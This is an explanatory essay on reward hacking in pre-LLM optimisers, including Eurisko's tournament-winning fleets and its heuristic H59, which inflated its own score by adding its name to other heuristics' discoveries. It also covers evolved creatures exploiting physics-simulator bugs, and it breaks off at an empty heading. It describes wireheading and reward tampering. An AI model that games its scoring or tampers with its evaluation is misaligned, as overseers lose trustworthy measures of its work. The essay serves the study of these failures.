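# How automated programs exploited loopholes in software before large language models, and how this came to be called hacking

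## How a program that searches for a high score finds loopholes

Reward hacking is when a computer program gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. The name has been common since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* surveyed ways in which machine-learning systems might do unintended harm. The behaviour is much older than the name, and older than large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. From the early 1980s on, researchers wrote programs that searched for good designs, strategies or pieces of code. Some of the results scored extremely well but were useless, because they depended on an error in a simulator, a gap in a test or a bug in a game.

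For a long time these stories circulated mostly by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers to send in their stories, received 90 and printed 32. Some of the 32 describe solutions that were better than anyone had expected, rather than loopholes. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for.

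### The loop

These programs are optimisers, and they all repeat the same few steps. The optimiser proposes a candidate, which may be a lens, a set of rules for a war game or a control program for a robot. Software runs the candidate, and a scoring program gives it a score. The optimiser keeps the candidate if the score is high and otherwise drops it. Then it proposes another, usually by altering one it has kept.

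*Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes a simple search of this kind. The program starts with a random string of n zeros and ones, which can encode any design. It copies the string, flipping each digit with probability 1/n, so that one digit changes on average. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, the program keeps the copy and discards the original; otherwise it discards the copy. It then repeats the process with the string it kept. People use methods like this when they have no special algorithm for their problem, sometimes because scoring candidates is the only way to learn anything about it. In that situation, the score is the only information the search receives.

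The intended value V of a candidate is how well it does what the designer wanted, and its measured score S is the number the scoring program returns. Designers seldom have a formula for V that they could use as the score. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make the same distinction for a regulator who has a true goal but, lacking complete information, can act only on a proxy for it. A loophole is a gap that lets a candidate have a high S but a low V, and an exploit is behaviour that uses the gap.

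Lehman and colleagues describe a 1990s experiment in which Karl Sims searched for simulated creatures that could move over land. He scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. They scored high because a falling tower covers ground quickly, but they were almost useless for his purpose because they didn't walk or crawl.

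### Two families of optimiser

Most of the older cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which are loosely modeled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidates, copies them with random changes (mutations), often mixes parts of two parents, and gives the better scorers more offspring. A candidate's score is called its fitness, and the formula for it is the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues compare the method to horse breeding, where the breeder chooses which animals to mate. Another variant has no fitness function. Small self-copying programs compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves fastest spread. Researchers use this variant mainly to study evolution itself, while engineers nearly always write a fitness function.

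Reinforcement learning uses the same loop in a different form. A program called the agent takes an action in some situation and receives a reward, a number that may be zero most of the time. In a maze, the exit might be worth 10 points and every other square nothing. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. The agent must also try actions whose value is still unknown, or it would settle on the first tolerable route. Here the policy is the candidate and the total reward is S. A fitness function usually grades a whole run at the end, but reward can arrive step by step, so training can reinforce the particular action that triggered a bug. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong across a wide range of environments.

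### Where a loophole can lie

A loophole can come from the choice of score. Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses, and its best design beat two earlier families of solutions by a factor of two, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In this case, which Lehman and colleagues also record, the calculations were correct. The design met the formal specification, which didn't limit thickness because no optician would have needed such a limit.

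In a simulator, the calculation itself can be wrong. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms to score them. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next run returned an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model had worked well for the arrangements physicists normally gave it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern extremal, meaning that selection pushes candidates into a region where the previous relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

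Tests also have gaps because a test suite checks a program on a finite number of inputs. If a sorting test uses ten lists of numbers, a program that has only stored the ten correct answers will pass it, just like a program that sorts. Lehman and colleagues add that people write tests with human programmers in mind. Such tests tend to leave out failures that no human programmer would produce.

A game's code can differ from the rules its makers intended, and where it does, the code determines the score. By 2016, reinforcement-learning agents had found glitches that let them win video games, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

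The last place a loophole can occur is in the optimiser's own records. The computer must store each score in memory, along with which candidate earned it, so a candidate that can write to that memory can have a high score without performing the task at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the general point about hardware: a sensor or a set of transistors must compute even a board game's score, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could alter that hardware. Researchers call this wireheading. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a teacher changing the grades, which raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. Unlike other loopholes, this kind removes all connection between the score and what the candidate does at the task.

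### How many tries it takes

If one random candidate in 10,000 hits a loophole, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent candidates hits it is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.9999^1,000). The chance rises to about 63 per cent with 10,000 candidates and about 99.995 per cent with 100,000, of which ten on average will hit it.

If one in 10,000 candidates exploits a loophole, a careful designer who checks 20 random candidates by hand before starting the run has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing one that does. So designers who miss what their programs find aren't necessarily careless. The one in 10,000 is only an assumption, and in a real project nobody knows the true share.

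The share of solutions that do the task also matters. If one candidate in a million does the task, one in ten thousand is an exploit, and both kinds score equally well, then the first high scorer in a random search is an exploit 100 times out of 101. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing the task, which suggests that such odds are not rare. One of their cases shows the effect of shares without a loophole. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the wiring of small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers by fine corrections to left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light in eccentric loops. The settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the space of possible wirings, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part.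 The spinning robots did the task, and they resemble the exploits only in that a search tends to return whatever is plentiful among the high scorers.

### Why partial exploits speed things up

Blind sampling rarely finds an exploit that depends on several conditions at once. If an exploit requires 20 particular bits of the string to be right, a random string will have all of them right once in 2^20 tries on average, or about once in a million.

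Suppose the score now rises by one point for each condition that holds, and the program uses the copying algorithm that Lehre and Oliveto describe. When k of the n digits are still wrong, the next copy corrects one of them and leaves the rest unchanged with probability at least k/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is then at most e·n/k tries. Adding up the waits from k = n down to k = 1 shows that the whole exploit takes at most e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) tries on average, or about 196 for 20 conditions.

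| Conditions that must all hold | Blind sampling, average tries | Copying with partial credit, average tries (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 196 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 465 |

The gain comes entirely from the partial credit. If the score stays at zero until every condition holds, the algorithm has nothing to guide it, and Lehre and Oliveto prove that it then needs exponentially many tries. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites a 1999 result by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer that puts the average at about 1.58 times 2^n for a string of n digits. This is slightly worse than blind sampling, because in more than a third of its rounds the algorithm flips no digit and scores the same string again.

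Loopholes vary in how easy they are for a search to find. Sims's falling creatures were near the easy end, because a slightly taller body falls slightly further and scores slightly higher. A bug that does nothing until a program performs one exact sequence of moves is near the hard end, and a search will probably find it late or never unless the sequence is short or the number of tries is enormous. Partial credit also helps a search find honest solutions, so much depends on whether the loophole or the honest solution raises the score earlier.

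Once the search has found an exploit, the copying rule makes it hard to remove, because a later candidate that does the task properly but scores lower never replaces it. Lehre and Oliveto point out that each round has some chance, however small, of producing any possible string, so the algorithm is certain to reach the optimum eventually. The optimum is the candidate with the highest S, so if that candidate is an exploit rather than a good design, running the search for longer will lead to the exploit.

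### No intention needed

A program can find a loophole without understanding the task or knowing that the loophole is one. The line of the algorithm that decides what survives compares two scores, and it contains neither V nor any representation of what the designer meant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write data outside its allotted memory. If such an error in the reward function yields a very high reward, then to the agent it is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Lehman and colleagues likewise write that evolution lacks foresight and intention, though they also speak of cheating and mischief in their anecdotes. For the algorithms above, these words are best read as shorthand for a comparison of scores. Whether they fit a system that does represent its designers' wishes is a separate question.

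This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. How much worse it becomes depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose a candidate's score S is its true value V plus an error, and that V and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates with a score of 4 then have an average true value of 2. Selecting for high scores favors lucky errors as well as good candidates, which Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid, but the high scorers are still well above average. Now add a bug that gives one candidate in 10,000 an extra 100 points regardless of quality. Candidates that hit the bug outrank all the others, but their average true value is 0, the same as that of a random draw.

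*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law holds only in a weak form when errors in the score are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large true values, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value. Many loopholes in simulators, games and test suites produced large, sudden errors like these, and an implausibly good score was often the first sign that something had gone wrong.

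## Eurisko, 1981 to 1983: loopholes in a war game and in the program's own scoring

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began Eurisko in 1976 as a program to discover new concepts and new rules of thumb in any field he described to it. Eurisko designed fleets of imaginary spaceships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982, by exploiting loopholes in the game. One of Eurisko's rules also exploited a loophole in Lenat's own program to score 999 out of a possible 1,000, one of the earliest implausible scores on record. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the fleets and explains how the rule got its score.

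### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko kept everything it worked with in records that Lenat called units, which had named fields, or slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, had slots for the categories the gun belonged to, the damage it did, and the person or rule that had created the unit. Another slot, named Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000.

The energy gun started with a Worth of 500. In the simulated battles, ships could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, so ships that relied on the guns kept losing, and the Worth sank to 100. A separate number, MyWorth, rated the program's unit for the energy gun by how fruitful the work on it had been. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons without finding a useful one.

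Rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, were units too. One was, in effect, to try making a more general version of any operation that had often succeeded. The program kept lists of tasks in order of priority. It took the top task, collected the heuristics that might help with it, and ran them until they finished or the time allowance ran out. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with a higher Worth score, and it could delete those with a low one.

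Because heuristics were units, one heuristic could rewrite another. Lenat designed Eurisko this way because of a problem with his earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started from elementary set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers, but then stopped making much progress. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), reports that the share of good ideas in AM's output dropped from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and that the next program should be able to make its own heuristics.

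### A trillion credits

Traveller was a science-fiction game whose publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, held a tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron on the July 4 weekend. Each entrant designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, following about 200 pages of rules in three books. The fleets then fought in six knockout rounds.

Lenat thought the game suited Eurisko for two reasons. Most battles were tactically trivial, so the designs decided them. There were also too many designs to check one by one, because a ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 values each, giving about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship.

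He typed in 146 units by hand, describing things such as weapons, armour and kinds of damage. Two of the units represented the activities of playing a game and running a simulation. He also added three heuristics for managing simulated battles. One let the program declare a winner early if the ratio of strengths kept moving in one side's favour. According to Lenat, nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen anyone play it.

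Eurisko started from a fleet that Lenat supplied: twenty large, fairly fast, moderately armoured ships, each with one huge gun. This was close to the design that the game's makers had found best with their own computer model, which used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under linear constraints. Eurisko altered the fleet, threw out designs that broke the game's rules, and simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then listed the differences between winner and loser and wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have picked the winner.

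Eurisko checked the candidate rules against the battles already on record. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each obeyed one candidate and violated the others, and had them fight. If the results were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it kept all the candidates at a somewhat lower Worth and tried a very different design next. At first it altered the designs at random. Later the rules it had accumulated (more ships, more armour, smaller ships) guided the changes.

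By the time of the paper, this had taken 1,300 hours of computing on Xerox 1100 machines. Johnson reports some 10,000 battles, or about eight minutes each if both figures cover the same runs, which they may not. The energy gun's unit has a creation date of 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament, and a month has only about 720 hours. So either several machines ran at once, as Lenat says they sometimes did, or the 1,300 hours include the work for 1982.

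### Why the tricks worked

Most entrants brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each, high agility, little armour and many secondary energy weapons. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five of them were slow and heavily armoured, with a large number of small missile weapons. The armour made the opponents' energy weapons useless. Their big guns could destroy a ship with one shot, but a shot that would have ruined a giant was wasted on a small ship, and there were 96 targets. Lenat describes a typical battle:

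| Exchanges of fire so far | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | not given |

In the first exchange Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5, but Eurisko's losses were less than a sixth of its fleet, while the opponent's were a quarter of his. Each big gun the opponent lost also reduced Eurisko's losses in the next exchange.

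Eurisko concluded from its battles that almost every design decision should use a value close to the extreme, but not the extreme itself. Its fleet fit this rule, with 96 ships when the limit was 100, and main ships with an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum.

Some tricks depended on a single line in the rules. When a ship took a hit on its crew, the number of people aboard dropped to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first crew hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship, whereas a crew of 99 or 100 would have dropped to 10. Most of the ships also carried a single laser among their 50 or so weapon batteries. It was useless for shooting, but the rules distributed damage over a ship in a somewhat unrealistic way, and the laser was there to absorb some of it.

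Eurisko discovered the unhittable ship by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet could not be finished off because the larger ships' weapons could not hit its last survivor, a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile lifeboat. The program turned this into a rule that every fleet should include such a ship. A more general rule then started a search for something that could destroy it, in case an opponent had the same idea. The search produced a ship with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator. Players usually ignored that weapon because its broad beam glances off armour, but it is very easy to aim, and a lifeboat has no armour to deflect the beam.

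No opponent had a lifeboat, so the hunter was not needed. Eurisko's own lifeboat mattered only in the final, as a threat. The other finalist also had heavily armoured ships with low agility and few large weapons. Lenat pointed out to him that the rules let ships withdraw and repair themselves. Lenat said that if Eurisko's side began to lose, he would leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. In the second round, too, an opponent had resigned before firing a shot.

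That finalist had arrived at a less extreme version of the same fleet, apparently without Eurisko, so a human player could find the main weakness in the rules.

For 1982 the organisers, among other changes, banned the repair of damaged ships. This made the lifeboat almost worthless, since a fleet that withdrew behind it would come back no stronger. Most of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but according to Lenat, Eurisko's general rules still held. The nearly extreme rule quickly produced a ship with practically no defence, and most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour at all, the reverse of the year before. The paper doesn't explain why this worked. A contributor to *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a discussion thread among Traveller players, attributes it to the higher level of technology allowed in 1982, at which engine power, and therefore agility,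 cost much less. Eurisko's fleet won again, and again the last opponent resigned without firing.

In his paper, Lenat looked forward to the 1983 tournament. By the time he spoke to Johnson, the organisers had told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he had stayed away.

Lenat called these discoveries loopholes, "anomalies" and "fortuitous interactions among rules". He acknowledged that few of them would apply to real naval design. He did not regard this as a failure, because he had set out to win a tournament, and the fleets won it. The tricks did defeat the purpose of the game's designers, who had meant the rules to model war in space.

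### H59

The loophole inside Eurisko defeated Lenat's purpose. It involved a heuristic called H59, one of the first the program made. H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, which excited Lenat and his colleagues. When they read it, they could not see what was so good about it, so they watched it run.

Eurisko recorded which heuristics had discovered each new conjecture, and a heuristic earned credit for the valuable discoveries listed under its name. Whenever another heuristic produced a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and its Worth rose as though it had helped. Because the program gave priority to heuristics with high Worth, the increase would also have given H59 more chances to run.

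The only thing that looked wrong was H59's name on the list of discoverers. The conjectures were as good as before, and the true discoverers were still listed. In the terms of the previous section, H59 had a measured score close to the maximum and an intended value of zero. Later researchers called interference with the machinery that computes a score "reward tampering", and what H59 did comes close to it.

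Lenat found this "finessing" of the evaluation mechanism particularly hard to prevent. A check on who could write to the list of discoverers would itself have been part of Eurisko's code, which the heuristics could alter. Lenat reports that all of the heuristics could have removed a safeguard, but he doesn't say that any did. The group eventually set apart a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

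The openness was deliberate, and it had already produced some odd results. Eurisko had units for two functions of Lisp, the language it was written in. EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents, which usually takes longer. Eurisko correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, and a heuristic suggested running the EQ test first inside EQUAL to save time. To Lenat's surprise, this did save time, because a small bug in Xerox's version of Lisp made EQUAL slow when the two things were identical. The discovery led to an immediate fix.

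Eurisko then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. The replacements were faster, but most were "downright bugs" because the code needed EQUAL. Eurisko also began to overwrite memory that Lisp relied on, which Lenat found hard to stop. Its changes to the code that controlled its own operation always produced bugs.

The program removed some bad heuristics. It once tried to generalise a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the quick first test of whether H12 might be relevant to a task. The new version passed this test much more often, but it passed the stricter second test, which confirmed relevance, no more often than before. The program deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the change. A separate test could therefore expose a useless heuristic, but until Lenat stepped in, nothing checked the names on the list of discoverers.

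Lenat tells the story of H59 as one of two examples of what he calls strange "bugs". The second came from an experiment he describes as daring but ill-advised. Eurisko created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Because this heuristic was also machine-made, it was on its own list. Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, and "the problem solved itself". This bug arose by accident because rules could act on other rules, and it exploited nothing and gained no score. If the deletions had gone in another order, Eurisko could have lost many of the heuristics it had made.

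### How good is the evidence?

The tournament wins are well documented. Lenat cites a report of the 1981 results in the game's own magazine, which printed his whole fleet, and players have circulated the list ever since. It has 96 ships in six classes, including the 75 armoured ships of the main class. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post on the current publisher's forum, collins355 notes that ten small craft travelled inside larger ones. The list gives the larger ships exactly ten berths.

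The crew trick is harder to find in the 1981 list. No class on it has a crew of 101, and the main class has 131. A crew hit would still have left 100 people on a ship of 131, so the trick could have worked the same way if the ship needed no more than that. The figures of 99 and 101 may also belong to the 1982 fleet, or Lenat may have simplified them for the paper.

Players have also argued that the 1981 fleet was illegal because it relied on drop tanks, which are disposable external fuel tanks, to travel as far as the tournament required. Another participant in the *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* thread replies that the organisers did not ban drop tanks until 1983. Lenat's paper supports this, listing their removal among the changes to come in 1983.

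Some retellings have changed the details. One magazine article quoted in the thread describes Eurisko's 1981 fleet as agile little spacecraft, but most of its ships were slow and heavy. The thread's first contributor also understood from the article that the program had learned to destroy its own damaged ships to keep the fleet fast, which Lenat's paper does not mention. In a 2025 blog post, *Note to Self*, a hobbyist trying to establish the basic facts thought the episode was turning into folklore.

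It is much less clear how much of the work the program did. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He also said that the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, and that neither could have won alone. Lenat's is the only first-hand account of those mornings, and he had good reason to think well of his program.

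*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that simulation deserves nearly all the credit for the win, because the game was vulnerable to anyone who could play it many times on a computer. This is plausible because most tournament battles took two to four hours, so playing 10,000 of them by hand would have taken at least 20,000 hours. One commenter on the post goes further and thinks that Lenat won and that Eurisko only did the tedious calculations.

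Two things count against the simplest version of this. The game's makers had also used a computer, and their model had led them to favour about 20 giant ships, so computing power alone was not enough. And Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year, that would have been too little time for the program to settle on a winning fleet. If he was right about the timing, something carried over from 1981. It may have been the heuristics, as Lenat believed, but by then he also had a working simulator and a year's experience of what won.

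An experiment could have separated these explanations by running the same simulator for the same number of hours with purely random changes and with no human weeding, then comparing the fleets. Lenat reports something like the random-change test for a different task, the simulated evolution of animals, which hardly progressed when mutations were random and moved quickly when heuristics guided them. He reports no such comparison for Traveller.

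On either account, a search through thousands of simulated battles found weaknesses that the game's makers had missed, so the dispute matters more for Eurisko's reputation than for the study of loopholes.

Nobody seems to have repeated the win. The LessWrong post was a proposal, and the discussion below it contains no finished attempt. Another post there, *lets reimplement eurisko*, called for rebuilding the program. One commenter on that post was baffled to find almost no follow-up to Lenat's work. The commenter mentioned Ken Haase, a researcher who claimed to have improved on Eurisko, but found his paper vague and could not find his thesis online.

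For forty years, outsiders couldn't check the program itself either. Lenat didn't release Eurisko's code, and when people asked for it in later decades, he said he had kept no copy. He died in 2023. That November, a programmer using the pseudonym White_Flame searched a public archive of old Stanford computer files for file names from Lenat's thesis and found his directory, as described in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The directory, which had been password-protected until Lenat's death, held AM, Eurisko and some files related to Traveller. The code was dense and often had no comments, but it looked as if it might be complete.

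Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revived form of the old Lisp system, and White_Flame says that it needed almost no changes. So Eurisko existed and works, which answers the more extreme doubts. Neither programmer reports rerunning the fleet search or seeing H59. The recovered files may not be able to settle questions about either, because they come from Stanford's computer and Lenat ran the fleet search on Xerox machines.

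The evidence for H59 is therefore Lenat's paper and Johnson's article, which draws on the paper and the interview but differs in detail. Johnson writes that the heuristic searched the new concepts for the most valuable ones and entered its own name as their creator, so that in effect it "had learned how to cheat". Lenat's less dramatic version is preferable because he watched the heuristic run. He also had little to gain from inventing a fault in his own program that had at first fooled him.

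## Evolved creatures and controllers that exploited errors in physics simulators

Eurisko's simulated battles used the tournament's own rules, so a fleet that won in the simulator also won at the tournament. A physics simulator only approximates real physics, and an optimiser that exploits an error in the approximation gets a high score for something that couldn't happen outside the computer. Researchers who evolved bodies and controllers in simulation have encountered such exploits since the early 1990s. They also found cases where the simulated physics was right but the score was badly chosen, which require a different fix. Karl Sims's virtual creatures project had both problems.

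### Towers that fell over

Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, wanted animated creatures whose movements nobody had to design by hand. Each creature was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints, with a small network that read sensors in the blocks and computed the forces at the joints. The evolutionary algorithm varied the body and the network together, starting from random versions of both. A typical run had 300 creatures in each generation. The best-scoring fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. A hundred generations took about three hours on a 32-processor computer. If the survivors kept their old scores, the computer tested about 24,000 creatures in that time.

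This project produced the tall bodies that earned high speed scores by falling over. Lehman and colleagues report that some of them somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

The simulated physics was correct here, and real towers would have scored just as well. An upright tower stores energy that becomes motion when it falls. Suppose a uniform pole H metres tall topples without slipping and then lies still. Its centre has moved sideways by H/2 metres, so its average speed over the ten-second test is H/20 metres per second, or half a metre per second for a ten-metre pole. Doubling the height doubles the score, even if no joint moves.

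So Sims changed the test and left the physics alone. Before scoring each creature, he ran the simulation without joint forces or friction until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so that a tower would already have fallen. Friction had to be off because a falling body gets its sideways push from gripping the ground. Without friction, the body collapses more or less on the spot and carries no speed into the test.

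His score for swimming had similar protections. It gave more weight to speed in the last part of the test, so a single push at the start earned little. It also used the greatest distance from the starting point, so a creature gained nothing by swimming in circles.

### Swimmers and jumpers that gained energy

Other creatures exploited faults in the simulator. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers flew into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together in a particular way. Lehman and colleagues trace the twitching to the simulator's method of computing motion and the jumping to a bug in its collision code.

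A simulator computes motion in small time steps. Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest one, which treats the current velocity and acceleration as constant until the next step. The method works well for slow movements, but it adds energy to anything that swings back and forth.

The effect is easiest to see for a weight on a spring. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, h the length of the time step and ω its natural frequency in radians per second (one full swing is about 6.28 radians). The spring pulls the weight back with an acceleration of −ω²x. One Euler step therefore gives:

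new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²). If we put in the new values and multiply out, the terms +2hω²xv and −2hω²xv cancel, and what remains is:

new energy = old energy × (1 + (ωh)²)

The factor is always greater than 1, so the weight gains energy at every step. In a real frictionless spring, the energy would stay constant. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the gain depends on the frequency as follows.

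| Frequency (radians per second) | Energy multiplied per step by | Energy multiplied in one second by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0001 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.04 | about 50 |
| 50 | 1.25 | about 5 billion |

Fifty radians per second is about eight swings a second, which is fast but plausible. A programmer who tested the simulator on a slow pendulum would see an error of about 1 per cent after a second and might accept it. For small values of ωh, the energy grows over one second by a factor of about e^(ω²h). Doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, so the time step would have to be four times smaller to compensate. A search that rewards speed will therefore favour bodies that swing something fast.

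The parts that can do this are small. In Sims's published design, the force available at a joint grew with the cross-section of the parts it joined, as in animals, while mass grew with volume. A block half as long in every direction therefore has a quarter of the strength but only an eighth of the mass.

Sims's published simulator used spring forces to stop joints from bending too far and to handle slow collisions, so a part that rattled against the limit of its joint would have behaved much like the weight on a spring in the example. A swimming creature differs from that example, partly because the water took energy out of it while the integration error put energy in. Nobody seems to have recorded the time step of the early simulator or how fast the parts twitched, so the table shows how the exploit works but not how much energy Sims's swimmers gained.

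The jumpers' trick broke a different physical law. When two parts of a body collide, they push each other with equal force in opposite directions, so the collision alone can't move the body's centre of mass. The bug unbalanced these forces, and the resulting net force threw the creature upwards. In some runs, creatures also moved by hitting themselves with paddle-shaped limbs, which exploited a fault in how the simulator conserved momentum.

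This time Sims had to repair the simulator. The version he published in 1994 used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which calculates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the error is too large. At 50 radians per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method loses about 0.02 per cent of the energy per step, while Euler's method adds 25 per cent.

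The published simulator also took a shorter time step if a collision would otherwise push two blocks too far into each other, and it discarded creatures whose blocks overlapped at the start and could not be separated. Overlapping blocks push each other apart, so they would have supplied energy too, although Sims didn't give this as his reason.

In the same year, Sims warned that bugs that leak energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called this "a lazy and often amusing approach for debugging a physical modeling system", though not necessarily the most practical one. On the web page for his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims describes the outtakes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating", though he may have written that line later.

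The 1994 text directly supports the account of the falling towers, because it explains why the settling period was necessary. It gives only a general warning that applies to the twitching swimmers and the colliding corners. The details of those two cases come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues 24 years later, which Sims co-wrote.

### A corrected score that failed again

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work, using a different simulator to breed creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved.

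If a 15-centimetre creature is evenly built, its centre of gravity starts at about 7.5 centimetres and reaches about 14.5 at the top of the jump. An evenly built 30-centimetre tower has its centre of gravity at 15 centimetres, so it scores higher without moving. The physics was again correct, but the score measured height when he wanted a change in height.

For the next experiments, Krcah scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block stayed on the floor. Some very tall creatures then appeared to improve the jumps nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched them move, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot up into the air. The score measured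 the height of the foot, so it was roughly the length of the pole.

The second score fixed the first problem, but it worked only if the block lowest at the start remained the lowest, as it does in anything that jumps upright. Sims had published a slightly different score for jumping, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If this meant whichever part was lowest at each moment, as it seems to, the somersault would have earned very little, because the heavy head stays near the ground while the foot rises. Lehman and colleagues do not record whether or how Krcah dealt with the somersaults.

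From the scores alone, he would have concluded that the creatures had done very well on the quantity he had chosen to measure. The scores were odd only in being so high, so he had to look at the creatures' behaviour to find the problem.

### Bodies that set their own time step

Sims's twitching swimmers exploited a time step that was too coarse for them. Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a different version of the problem, because their simulator set the length of the step based on the creature's body.

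Researchers evolved the shapes of soft robots made of small cells to find ones that could travel across the ground. Shorter time steps make a simulation more accurate but slower. To save computing time, the simulator used a rule of thumb that robots with more cells were less stable, and gave them shorter time steps than robots with few cells.

The search produced robots with only a few cells that vibrated and drifted quickly over the ground. The simulator's time steps were so long that a cell at the bottom could be above the ground at one step and inside it at the next, without the simulator detecting the collision in between. The simulator then pushed the cell out with an upward force.

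The ground's upward push gave the cell extra energy. In a real collision, a soft body slows down as it squashes, and it gets back at most the energy it put in. In the simulator, the cell arrived inside the ground with its speed unchanged. If the upward force acts like a spring of stiffness k and the cell has sunk to a depth d, the simulator adds up to ½kd² of energy.

How far a cell sinks into the ground depends on the length of the simulator's time step. A cell dropped from 10 centimetres hits the ground at about 1.4 metres per second. With a step of 1 millisecond, it can sink up to 1.4 millimetres before the simulator reacts. With a step of 10 milliseconds, it can sink up to 14 millimetres, and the free energy is a hundred times greater. These step lengths are examples, not Cheney's settings. A robot that bounces many times a second gains this energy on every bounce.

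The search could therefore select for less accurate physics as well as for body shape. Each robot that lost a few cells was simulated slightly more coarsely and gained slightly more energy as a result. Small, incremental rewards like these make an exploit easy to find. Testing one typical robot would not have revealed the fault, because the rule of thumb gave a typical robot an adequate time step.

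Cheney and colleagues increased the damping when a robot touched the ground so that it bounced less, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less far into the ground. Only the last change dealt with the coarse steps directly. The minimum size kept the search away from the small robots for which the rule of thumb worked worst. Sims's published simulator had a more general protection because it shortened the step whenever a collision had gone too deep, whatever the creature's size.

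### Brakes that returned no number

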